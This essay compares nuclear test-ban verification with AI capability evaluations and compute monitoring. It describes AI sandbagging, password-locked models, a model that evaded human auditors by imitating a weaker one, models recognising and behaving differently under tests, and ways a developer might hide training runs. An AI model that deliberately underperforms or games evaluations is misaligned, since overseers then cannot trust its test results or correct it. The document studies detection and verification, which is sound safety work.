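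In late October 2025, President Trump said on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

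In February 2026 officials gave the phrase "equal basis" a different meaning. DiNanno said Trump was prepared to resume testing because of Russian and Chinese violations, according to The Washington Times (2026). Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, said the phrase meant that the United States would not keep to a strict zero-yield standard if others did not, but that it did not mean a return to huge atmospheric explosions, RFE/RL reported. AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) interpreted this as readiness to match the alleged Russian and Chinese tests.

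Yeaw said that observing the ban while adversaries tested would put America at "an intolerable disadvantage", the same words Paul Robinson of Sandia had used in 1999. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* quotes Yeaw asking what Russia and China were gaining from their tests. He was assuming that they had tested, and that they would do so only for a worthwhile gain. Even if they did test, they might have done so to solve a minor safety problem or maintain an existing weapon.

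By early October 2026 the United States had threatened to resume nuclear explosions but had not announced any. The September experiment by the National Nuclear Security Administration in Nevada used only chemical explosives. A full nuclear test would take longer to prepare. In 2012 the United States was officially required to be able to conduct one within 24 to 36 months, and the National Research Council expected that regulatory approval might take longer than the technical work.

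The administration argues that if rivals can test below the detection threshold without being caught, the United States should not rely on the moratorium and should be free to do the same. But matching their tests would not improve American monitoring, and open testing could remove the main limit on what rivals learn, which is that secret explosions have to be small. If the moratorium collapsed, China and Russia could openly conduct the multi-kiloton tests that both panels considered much more valuable.

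The United States also has less to learn than its rivals because it has already conducted more than 1,000 tests. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow an American return to full testing and use it to catch up. This argument is strong against large tests but weaker against a few tiny American experiments, which need not lead to full-scale testing elsewhere. They would, however, make it harder to object to similar experiments by other countries.

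Russia is also preparing its case against the United States. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force, and says that the administration's approach has put the voluntary moratorium in doubt.

Supporters of the treaty acknowledge that very small tests might escape detection, but see this as a reason for more openness. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on technical measures at their test sites while they wait for the treaty to enter into force and make inspections possible. Campaigners proposed something similar in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

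The Trump administration has also taken up part of this approach. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported on 6 October that the administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits. Visits that included Lop Nor and the Nevada site could make it harder to hide preparations for tests of hundreds of tons, but hydronuclear experiments in sealed vessels would remain much harder to rule out.

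## How small a dangerous capability can AI evaluations detect?

Seismologists describe a monitoring network by the smallest event it can detect, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. The same description would be useful for capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help make a biological weapon. Most of these tests concern large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or, as "agents", use other software to carry out long tasks. Developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

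A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers made too few attempts, or that they did a poor job of elicitation (bringing out the model's best performance). The model may also have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

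Each of these problems has a rough counterpart in test-ban monitoring. Chance failures resemble background noise, and weak elicitation resembles the loss of signal between an explosion and a station. Sandbagging resembles decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. Models known to have a hidden ability can serve the same purpose as calibration shots, the explosions of known size that seismologists use to check their methods.

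### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A detection threshold in the seismologists' sense would be the success rate at which testers have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The same algebra gives about 2.3/n for that rate.

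| Attempts | Highest rate still plausible after no successes | Rate with a 90 percent chance of detection | Chance of seeing a 1 percent ability at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 21% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, testers who make 100 attempts will see no successes more than a third of the time. Whether such a rare success matters depends on the task. A hacker can let a model try 1,000 times and will know at once which attempt worked. But someone who asks for a laboratory procedure 100 times may be unable to tell the one correct answer from the 99 wrong ones.

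The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks make 100 attempts. But if the model either can or cannot do a given task, the repeats add almost no information, and the model could still be able to do up to 26 percent of tasks of that kind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

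Multiple-choice tests have a higher detection threshold because guessing produces some correct answers. On 100 questions with four options each, a model needs 33 correct answers before guessing alone becomes an unlikely explanation. A model that knew 10 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would reach 33 only about half the time. It would have to know about 18 percent to reach that score 90 percent of the time.

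### Best and dependable performance

A single success rate can also hide large differences between similar questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and gave each model several tries.

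The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100 percent when only their best results counted. When they had to succeed consistently on repeated tries and on variants of the questions, they averaged 86 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

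A model that fails a dangerous task may have the ability but not use it reliably. Its best performance matters most when one success is enough, while reliability matters more in a long task with no chance to correct mistakes. A modest gain in reliability can suddenly make a long attack practical. If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, it will finish 20 steps in a row only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish them 82 percent of the time.

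### Weak elicitation

More attempts reduce sampling error, but they do not correct a handicap that every attempt shares, just as extra seismic stations cannot correct a wrong assumption about wave speed.

One common handicap is a small budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. On maths and academic questions, scores rose by about 22 percent with budgets of up to 5 million. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. With a limit of 10 million, testers would have recorded those tasks as failures no matter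 how many times they ran them.

AISI also built two simulated networks for models to attack, a company network and an industrial control system. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in the attack on the company network.

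Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. If that pattern continued, matching the gain from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens would require raising it to a billion. Testers will run out of money before they can show that a model has reached its limit, and a wealthy attacker may be able to spend more than the testers did.

Test records can at least show when the token limit was the problem. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers gave two models a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. One model hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. The other, which had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, hit it on 19 percent of its failures. The first model's failures are closer to missing data than to evidence that it couldn't do the tasks. But success rates in that exercise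 rose much more slowly beyond about 150,000 tokens, so a higher limit would probably have turned only some of the failures into successes.

Tools and instructions also matter. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation made a much larger difference on some agent tasks than switching to a newer version of the model. The way testers score an attempt can also hide an ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent may demonstrate dangerous skills in an attempt that it fails. Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that completed 22 of 32 steps would get the same score as one that completed none.

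Weak elicitation makes a model's capability look smaller than it is, much as a seismic signal weakens on its way to a station. Seismologists can measure how much a region weakens waves and correct for it, but evaluators do not know a model's best possible performance, so they cannot calculate how far short of it their results fell.

### Recovering a hidden ability

Researchers mostly study sandbagging in models that they have instructed or trained to underperform, so they know the true ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which give poor answers unless the prompt contains a particular password. They found that fine-tuning, a short course of further training, reliably restored the hidden ability. More recently, researchers have tried to restore it by changing a model's internal activity while it runs.

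In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 400 exam questions under two conditions. They told the models to answer correctly in one condition and gave them an incentive to answer wrongly in the other. They then measured how closely activity varied together across each model's attention heads, which are components that carry information between different parts of a text.

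Connections within groups of attention heads became sparser when the models underperformed, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points across all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, on average, and lowered accuracy under the honest instruction by at most 1.25 points. However, rewording the honest instruction also changed the connections by up to 0.24 points, not much less than the smallest drop. The method also needs a run in which the model is known to be trying, which an evaluator who suspects a model of underperforming may not have.

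Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared the internal activity of eleven password-locked models with and without the password. For each model, they found the main direction in which the two differed and set the activity along that direction to its unlocked value. This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction, and a direction found with school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge.

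In the one model where they varied the strength of the adjustment, accuracy stayed low until the adjustment was about 60 percent complete, then rose sharply. With a lock like this, elicitation that gets halfway may produce no improvement, so a lack of improvement is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Decoupling is more gradual, because a cavity that is somewhat too small lets through a somewhat larger signal.

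The method failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal activity again at every step of processing. The direction also differed between models instructed to underperform and models trained to do so, and a correction for one kind did not work on the other. Results from these artificial cases might not apply to sandbagging that arose by accident in ordinary training, just as decoupling experiments in salt are a poor guide to hard rock. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), some models trained to underperform resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results.

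### A blind test of the testers

Researchers who know which models are sandbagging have an easier job than real evaluators, so AISI, the research group FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic set up a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify those two. The first team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a real, weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team.

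The testers spent 160 working hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and wrote that the only model they would confidently release was Cedar, which was sandbagging on most of the tests. Measurements of Cedar's internal activity had pointed to deception, but the testers did not consider them reliable enough to use.

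In a second round, the testers had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its scores so much that they identified it as sandbagging, and they finished with two of five classifications correct. They ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model, which underperformed on hacking exercises. A later check showed that it would have raised that model's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

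The same training raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. A rise in the score therefore shows that a model can do more than it seemed to, but not that it was deliberately underperforming. Test ban monitoring involves a similar distinction between detecting an event and identifying it as a nuclear explosion. A government that wants to accuse another of testing must do both, whereas a developer choosing safeguards mainly needs to know the higher score.

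Fine-tuning worked on both sandbagging models in this contest. But by the same reasoning as for a run of failures, a method that works two times out of two could have a true success rate as low as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even eleven successes out of eleven, as in the study by Le and colleagues, could mean a true rate as low as 76 percent, and those eleven models were built in similar ways. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own.

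Evidence of sandbagging outside such experiments is limited. Bloom and Taylor, in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, reported no overt signs of it in the institute's recent test runs, though Cedar shows that a model can sandbag without leaving any. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks.

### Looking for signs in the answers

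Outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune a model or see its internal activity, so they must judge it by its answers alone. Psychologists test for faked memory loss by checking whether a person scores far below chance. Someone who does not know the answers will score about as well as chance, so a much lower score shows that the person knows them and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with two options each, a person who guesses has less than a 1 in 500 chance of scoring 35 or lower.

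*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured answers in particular positions rather than avoiding the correct ones, which the method cannot detect. It might still catch some models trained to underperform. Le and colleagues trained one to answer wrongly whenever the text suggested an evaluation, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 4 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model can avoid scoring below chance by imitating a weaker model, as Cedar did.

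Evaluators can also ask the same question in several ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* compares a sandbagging model to an employee who pretends to struggle. The employee has to decide where to fail each time, so their mistakes are inconsistent, unlike those of someone who really cannot do the task. The method still worked in tests where other methods that rely only on a model's answers failed. It would be less useful against a model that imitates a weaker one closely enough to copy its consistent mistakes.

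In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues examined a sandbagging detector that caught 89 percent of sandbagging answers when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but 2 percent when both came from the same model. The detector had learned to tell which model wrote the text. Seismologists guard against the same error by keeping records from any one test site out of the test data if the training data includes that site.

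A detector may also work poorly on kinds of deception that were not in its training data. Anthropic trained models to recognise their own lies and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The models scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

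### Models that recognise a test

To underperform only on tests, a model must be able to tell them from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 conversations and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best, so later models may well do better.

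These figures show how well models can recognise tests when asked directly, but models may be less likely to notice a test unprompted. The scores could also be too low if a model hid this ability. Measuring internal activity avoids both problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

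A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as when they did not say so. It also cites a study that found that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. But researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether its behaviour matched its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

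Seismology has no equivalent of this problem. A state may choose when and where to test, but the rock carries the waves the same way whether or not a station is recording them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most basic difference is that AI evaluations have no equivalent of magnitude. Seismologists can convert a magnitude into a yield, with known uncertainties, and compare explosions decades apart. Evaluators cannot convert a score of 40 percent on a hacking test into an amount of damage, or compare it with 40 percent on a biology test.

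The closest thing to a common scale is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI calculates it with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledges that its results understate what models can do because of this limit and its simple software for running agents. Without the limit, AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for the latest models, because its tasks are too short and the models succeed too often.

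Decoupling also has a physical limit, since in salt it can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of only about 70. Sandbagging has no comparable limit, because a model can lower its score to any level down to zero, and can do so on some subjects but not others. Evaluators therefore cannot multiply an evaluation's detection threshold by a known factor to find the largest ability a model could hide.

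Evaluators have a great advantage over seismologists, who get a single recording of each explosion and cannot examine the device. A developer can run a model thousands of times, inspect its internal activity and retrain it. Outside testers have this advantage only if the developer gives them the same access, and many can only send prompts and read the answers.

Finally, an explosion's yield can't change afterward, but people can add to a model's abilities after testing. A user may connect it to new tools or let it use ten times as many tokens, and anyone with access to the model's parameters can train it further. A result from a test with 10 million tokens and simple tools is evidence only of what the model can do under those conditions, so testers would have to repeat the evaluation whenever the conditions changed substantially.

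## How much assurance is enough when AI capabilities are monitored?

Capability evaluations cannot yet rule out a dangerous ability, so any agreement to limit AI would leave governments with some uncertainty. One way to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable is Paul Nitze's standard that monitors should detect a significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. To apply it to AI, governments would have to decide which violations are significant, how soon monitors must detect them, and what response would still work.

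### What would count as a significant violation?

An agreement could limit what an AI model can do or the resources developers use to build it. A limit on abilities addresses the danger directly but is hard to check. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can compare with objective standards, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). AI has no equivalent method for detecting harm before it happens, and research into models' internal workings does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

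Resources are easier to measure. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which leaves a large physical footprint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, therefore proposed monitoring the chips. The simplest rule would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

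Shavit also argued that failing to detect a training run less than twice the permitted size might have limited consequences, because a model's prediction errors fall at best logarithmically as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, doubling compute brings about 30 percent of that improvement. This resembles the argument that a nuclear cheater would learn little from a very small test.

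The argument is weaker for AI because a model's average error is a poor guide to its specific abilities. Shavit noted that researchers cannot reliably predict from these trends what a model will be able to do. A model trained with 1.9 times the permitted compute would probably be only slightly better on average, but a slight gain in reliability can make a long cyberattack practical.

### A limit that weakens every year

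Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely work at full speed, so assume that the developer gets 40 percent of it:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A kiloton is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1996, but 10²⁶ operations produce a better model each year because developers find more efficient ways to train. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the current rate. The table shows how quickly the limit would weaken at the example's rate.

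| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same performance | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days |

After three years, a developer could match the originally banned model with less than 4 percent of the permitted compute.

The limit would weaken even faster if AI sped up AI research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined factor of nine. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' progress in one, which would be a factor of 81. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year. The time the developer needs would then fall to 11 days after one year rather than after three years.

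Shavit suggested that the most worrying training runs may be those near the frontier, which will probably continue to need huge numbers of chips. This argument works if the main danger comes from new abilities that society has had no time to adapt to, but it does not help with a fixed danger, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, because producing that ability takes less compute each year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to search for smaller and smaller runs.

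### How soon could inspectors find a violation?

Under Shavit's plan, each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and keep a digital fingerprint of that copy. The developer would have to store a record of the training, including the data and settings. Inspectors who found a fingerprint could ask for the matching record and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved copy. The plan is meant to do this without revealing the developer's data or model to the inspectors.

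Inspectors would need to find only one chip from an illegal run. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, at random times, the chance that a chip has saved at least one after 30 days is:

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) = 0.95

If the run used a tenth of the developer's chips, each randomly chosen chip would have a 9.5 percent chance of containing evidence. Inspectors who checked 24 chips would have about a 91 percent chance of catching the run. If the run used only one chip in a hundred, they would need to check about 240 for a similar chance.

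Shavit aimed for a 90 percent chance of catching an illegal run within 30 days of its end. The table uses his figures for a worldwide stock of 10 million chips of the speed assumed above, and his estimate that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year.

| Smallest run to detect (operations) | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.4 million | 2,430 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 299,000 | 299 |
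| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 77,000 | 77 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6,000 | 6 |

He estimated that with chips three times as fast, detecting runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. Monitoring the largest runs therefore seems manageable, but detecting runs a tenth as large takes ten times as many inspections.

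Shavit's 90 percent figure is the chance of catching a run of at least twice the permitted size, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation. Inspectors could compensate by investigating any run that passes half the limit. In the example with 10,000 chips, the run would reach that point after 145 days, and inspectors would have another 145 days to find it before it reached the full limit. With 100,000 chips they would have only two weeks, so a monthly inspection could easily come too late.

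Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help a cheater, because inspectors would have more chances to find the chips. A cheater would do better to buy chips secretly, spread a training run across several companies or tamper with the chips' records. To counter these methods, Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, treating all owners as one large pool when sampling chips, and looking for physical signs of tampering.

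Some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring because owners also use them for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work apart from AI training. Hundreds of thousands of existing chips also lacked the necessary security features in 2023. A cheater could use exempt or untracked chips for training runs, and inspectors could detect only runs too large to hide this way. As algorithms improve, dangerous models will need less computing power, so more of them will fall below this minimum size. Shavit described the plan as a high-level design with unsolved problems, not something ready to build.

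### What response would still be possible?

A state that has secretly tested a nuclear device still has to build and deploy weapons based on the results, which gives other countries time to react. A finished AI model can be useful immediately. Shavit pointed out that people could copy it without anyone noticing and run it on consumer hardware, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it does. Detecting the training run 30 days after it ended could justify sanctions but might not stop the developer from benefiting from the model.

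Monitors of AI may need to report suspected violations during training, when authorities could still stop the run or seize the chips. A low threshold for investigation would then be more valuable than certainty about a completed violation. With such a threshold, inspectors would investigate many legal runs, just as seismologists must examine many earthquakes to find a small explosion.

Several kinds of evidence could shorten the delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, grouped as on-chip, off-chip and personnel-based. Its methods include devices that tap a data centre's network, sensors that help estimate how much computing is done there, and reruns of part of the declared work. Whistleblower programmes could reveal activity that the equipment misses.

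Layers of monitoring help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 30 percent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But a government that controlled the data centre, its network and its staff might defeat all three at once. Equipment that inspectors had installed only at declared data centres would also miss an undeclared one.

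### The nuclear precedent

The record of nuclear arms control is somewhat encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compared monitoring under treaties on nuclear proliferation, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear testing. It found that the strongest widely used system for each type of treaty had no known major failures and had detected every known attempt at a serious violation.

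But there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three and monitors detected all of them, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

The IAEA's inspectors originally concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Baker concluded from this history that every one of the strongest verification systems replaced a weaker one. He therefore recommended building a limited system for AI first, with legal powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

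He considered three main obstacles to monitoring AI chips: fear of exposing secrets, cost, and the lack of legal precedents. He thought that, with enough preparation, each would become no harder to overcome than its nuclear counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive measures, such as disclosing the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Governments would also need secure ways to inspect chips at an acceptable price.

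Baker acknowledged that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority. His optimism also depends on having time to prepare. Iraq's weapons programme took years, while faster AI research could leave much less time to repair a weak verification system after its first failure.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

A recent case shows how much outsiders can learn about an AI company that cooperates. From August to October 2026, researchers from the evaluation group METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they spent 11 weeks examining data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They also studied employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. No treaty applied, and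 Anthropic had broken no agreement by speeding up its research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance, which on the simplest reading would alone have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was.

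The public cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

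The doubling matters because it is part of one of the two ways to meet the capability threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. The first is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. In addition, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration.

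Even this detailed definition leaves room for disagreement, as does the test ban treaty, which doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Anthropic had already clarified the wording in April after readers said it was unclear. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites METR's calculation that the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range of METR's later estimate.

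In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

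On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Eight days earlier, it had acknowledged in a financial filing that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after the fact.

### Early signs and late proof

Allowing for expected acceleration addresses a delay in measurement. Zinner explains that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic's announcement came 118 days after 15 July. If the company had already doubled its pace by that date, it would have made almost eight months' worth of ordinary progress before the announcement.

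Measuring how fast researchers work could give earlier warning than measuring overall AI progress. Cotra estimated that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, which AI assistance does not increase at the same rate, and new ideas become harder to find. She called the estimate very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, researchers would be working much faster well before the overall pace doubled.

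The early evidence is less reliable, though. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. The later evidence is also becoming harder to gather, whereas seismic monitoring has improved over the decades. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

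### Would this satisfy either standard?

METR's assessment would fail a strict standard that required monitors to detect every crossing of the threshold. It gives good evidence that progress had sped up, since the whole range is above one, but it cannot show whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. Outsiders would also have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

Under an effective standard, whether assurance is enough depends on who needs to respond. Anthropic and METR had enough information to recognise that the company was near the threshold, and METR judged the risk from the July models to be low. A delay of a few months was therefore probably acceptable in this case. A government that wanted to decide for itself how to respond would be in a weaker position. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) proposed that Congress obtain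 the full report, which would help the American government but not other countries.

Anthropic's threshold includes expected acceleration, which lets the company act earlier, before the evidence is conclusive, but makes its judgment harder to verify. The redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, which outsiders therefore cannot check. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the same decision if meeting the threshold had required it to stop training, since a company has less reason to delay an announcement when the consequences are mild.

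According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's commitments at this threshold include pursuing certain published safety goals. The current policy includes plans to record all critical AI development work, search those records for security threats, test the models' behaviour and publish reports for outside review. These steps could reduce the danger from acceleration, but they do not require Anthropic to slow down.

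Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Stronger action therefore depends partly on whether AI companies can verify each other's behaviour. The redactions show how hard this would be, because the details that might convince a rival could also help it move faster. An inspector trusted by all the companies could examine those details without publishing them, as METR did at Anthropic, but the companies would have to accept its conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

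### Whether a small breach stays small

The case for accepting imperfect monitoring is strongest if small violations bring only small benefits. A cheater that wanted a large advantage would then have to break the rules on a scale that inspectors could probably detect. Even a moderate chance of exposure might deter cheating if the consequences were serious. Monitoring could also improve over time, as it did under the nuclear treaties.

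If governments refuse any agreement until monitors are nearly certain to detect every illegal training run, they may never gain the access and experience they need to improve detection. In the meantime, they would know less about each other's AI development than they would under an imperfect agreement.

Advocates of stricter monitoring can reply that AI may lack this safety margin. One undetected training run could produce a model that others copy many times, or that helps its developer build a better one. Poor monitoring may also make an agreement unstable. Baker warned that it deters fewer violations, makes them harder to stop, and gives states a reason to cheat before others do.

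The two sides disagree about whether an undetected violation will stay small long enough for others to find it and respond. Suppose an agreement bans AI research from going faster than its earlier pace, and a developer secretly doubles its speed. If monitors discover this after 30 days, the developer is 30 days ahead. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, which would give a lead of 3 to 57 days. Others might be able to manage a lead of that size. But if each advance speeds up the next, the lead could grow faster than governments can negotiate a response.

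Cotra thought it reasonable to expect AI progress to compound rapidly, since better AI could speed up its own development even more. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public cannot examine some of the best available evidence on whether small violations could grow into large ones.
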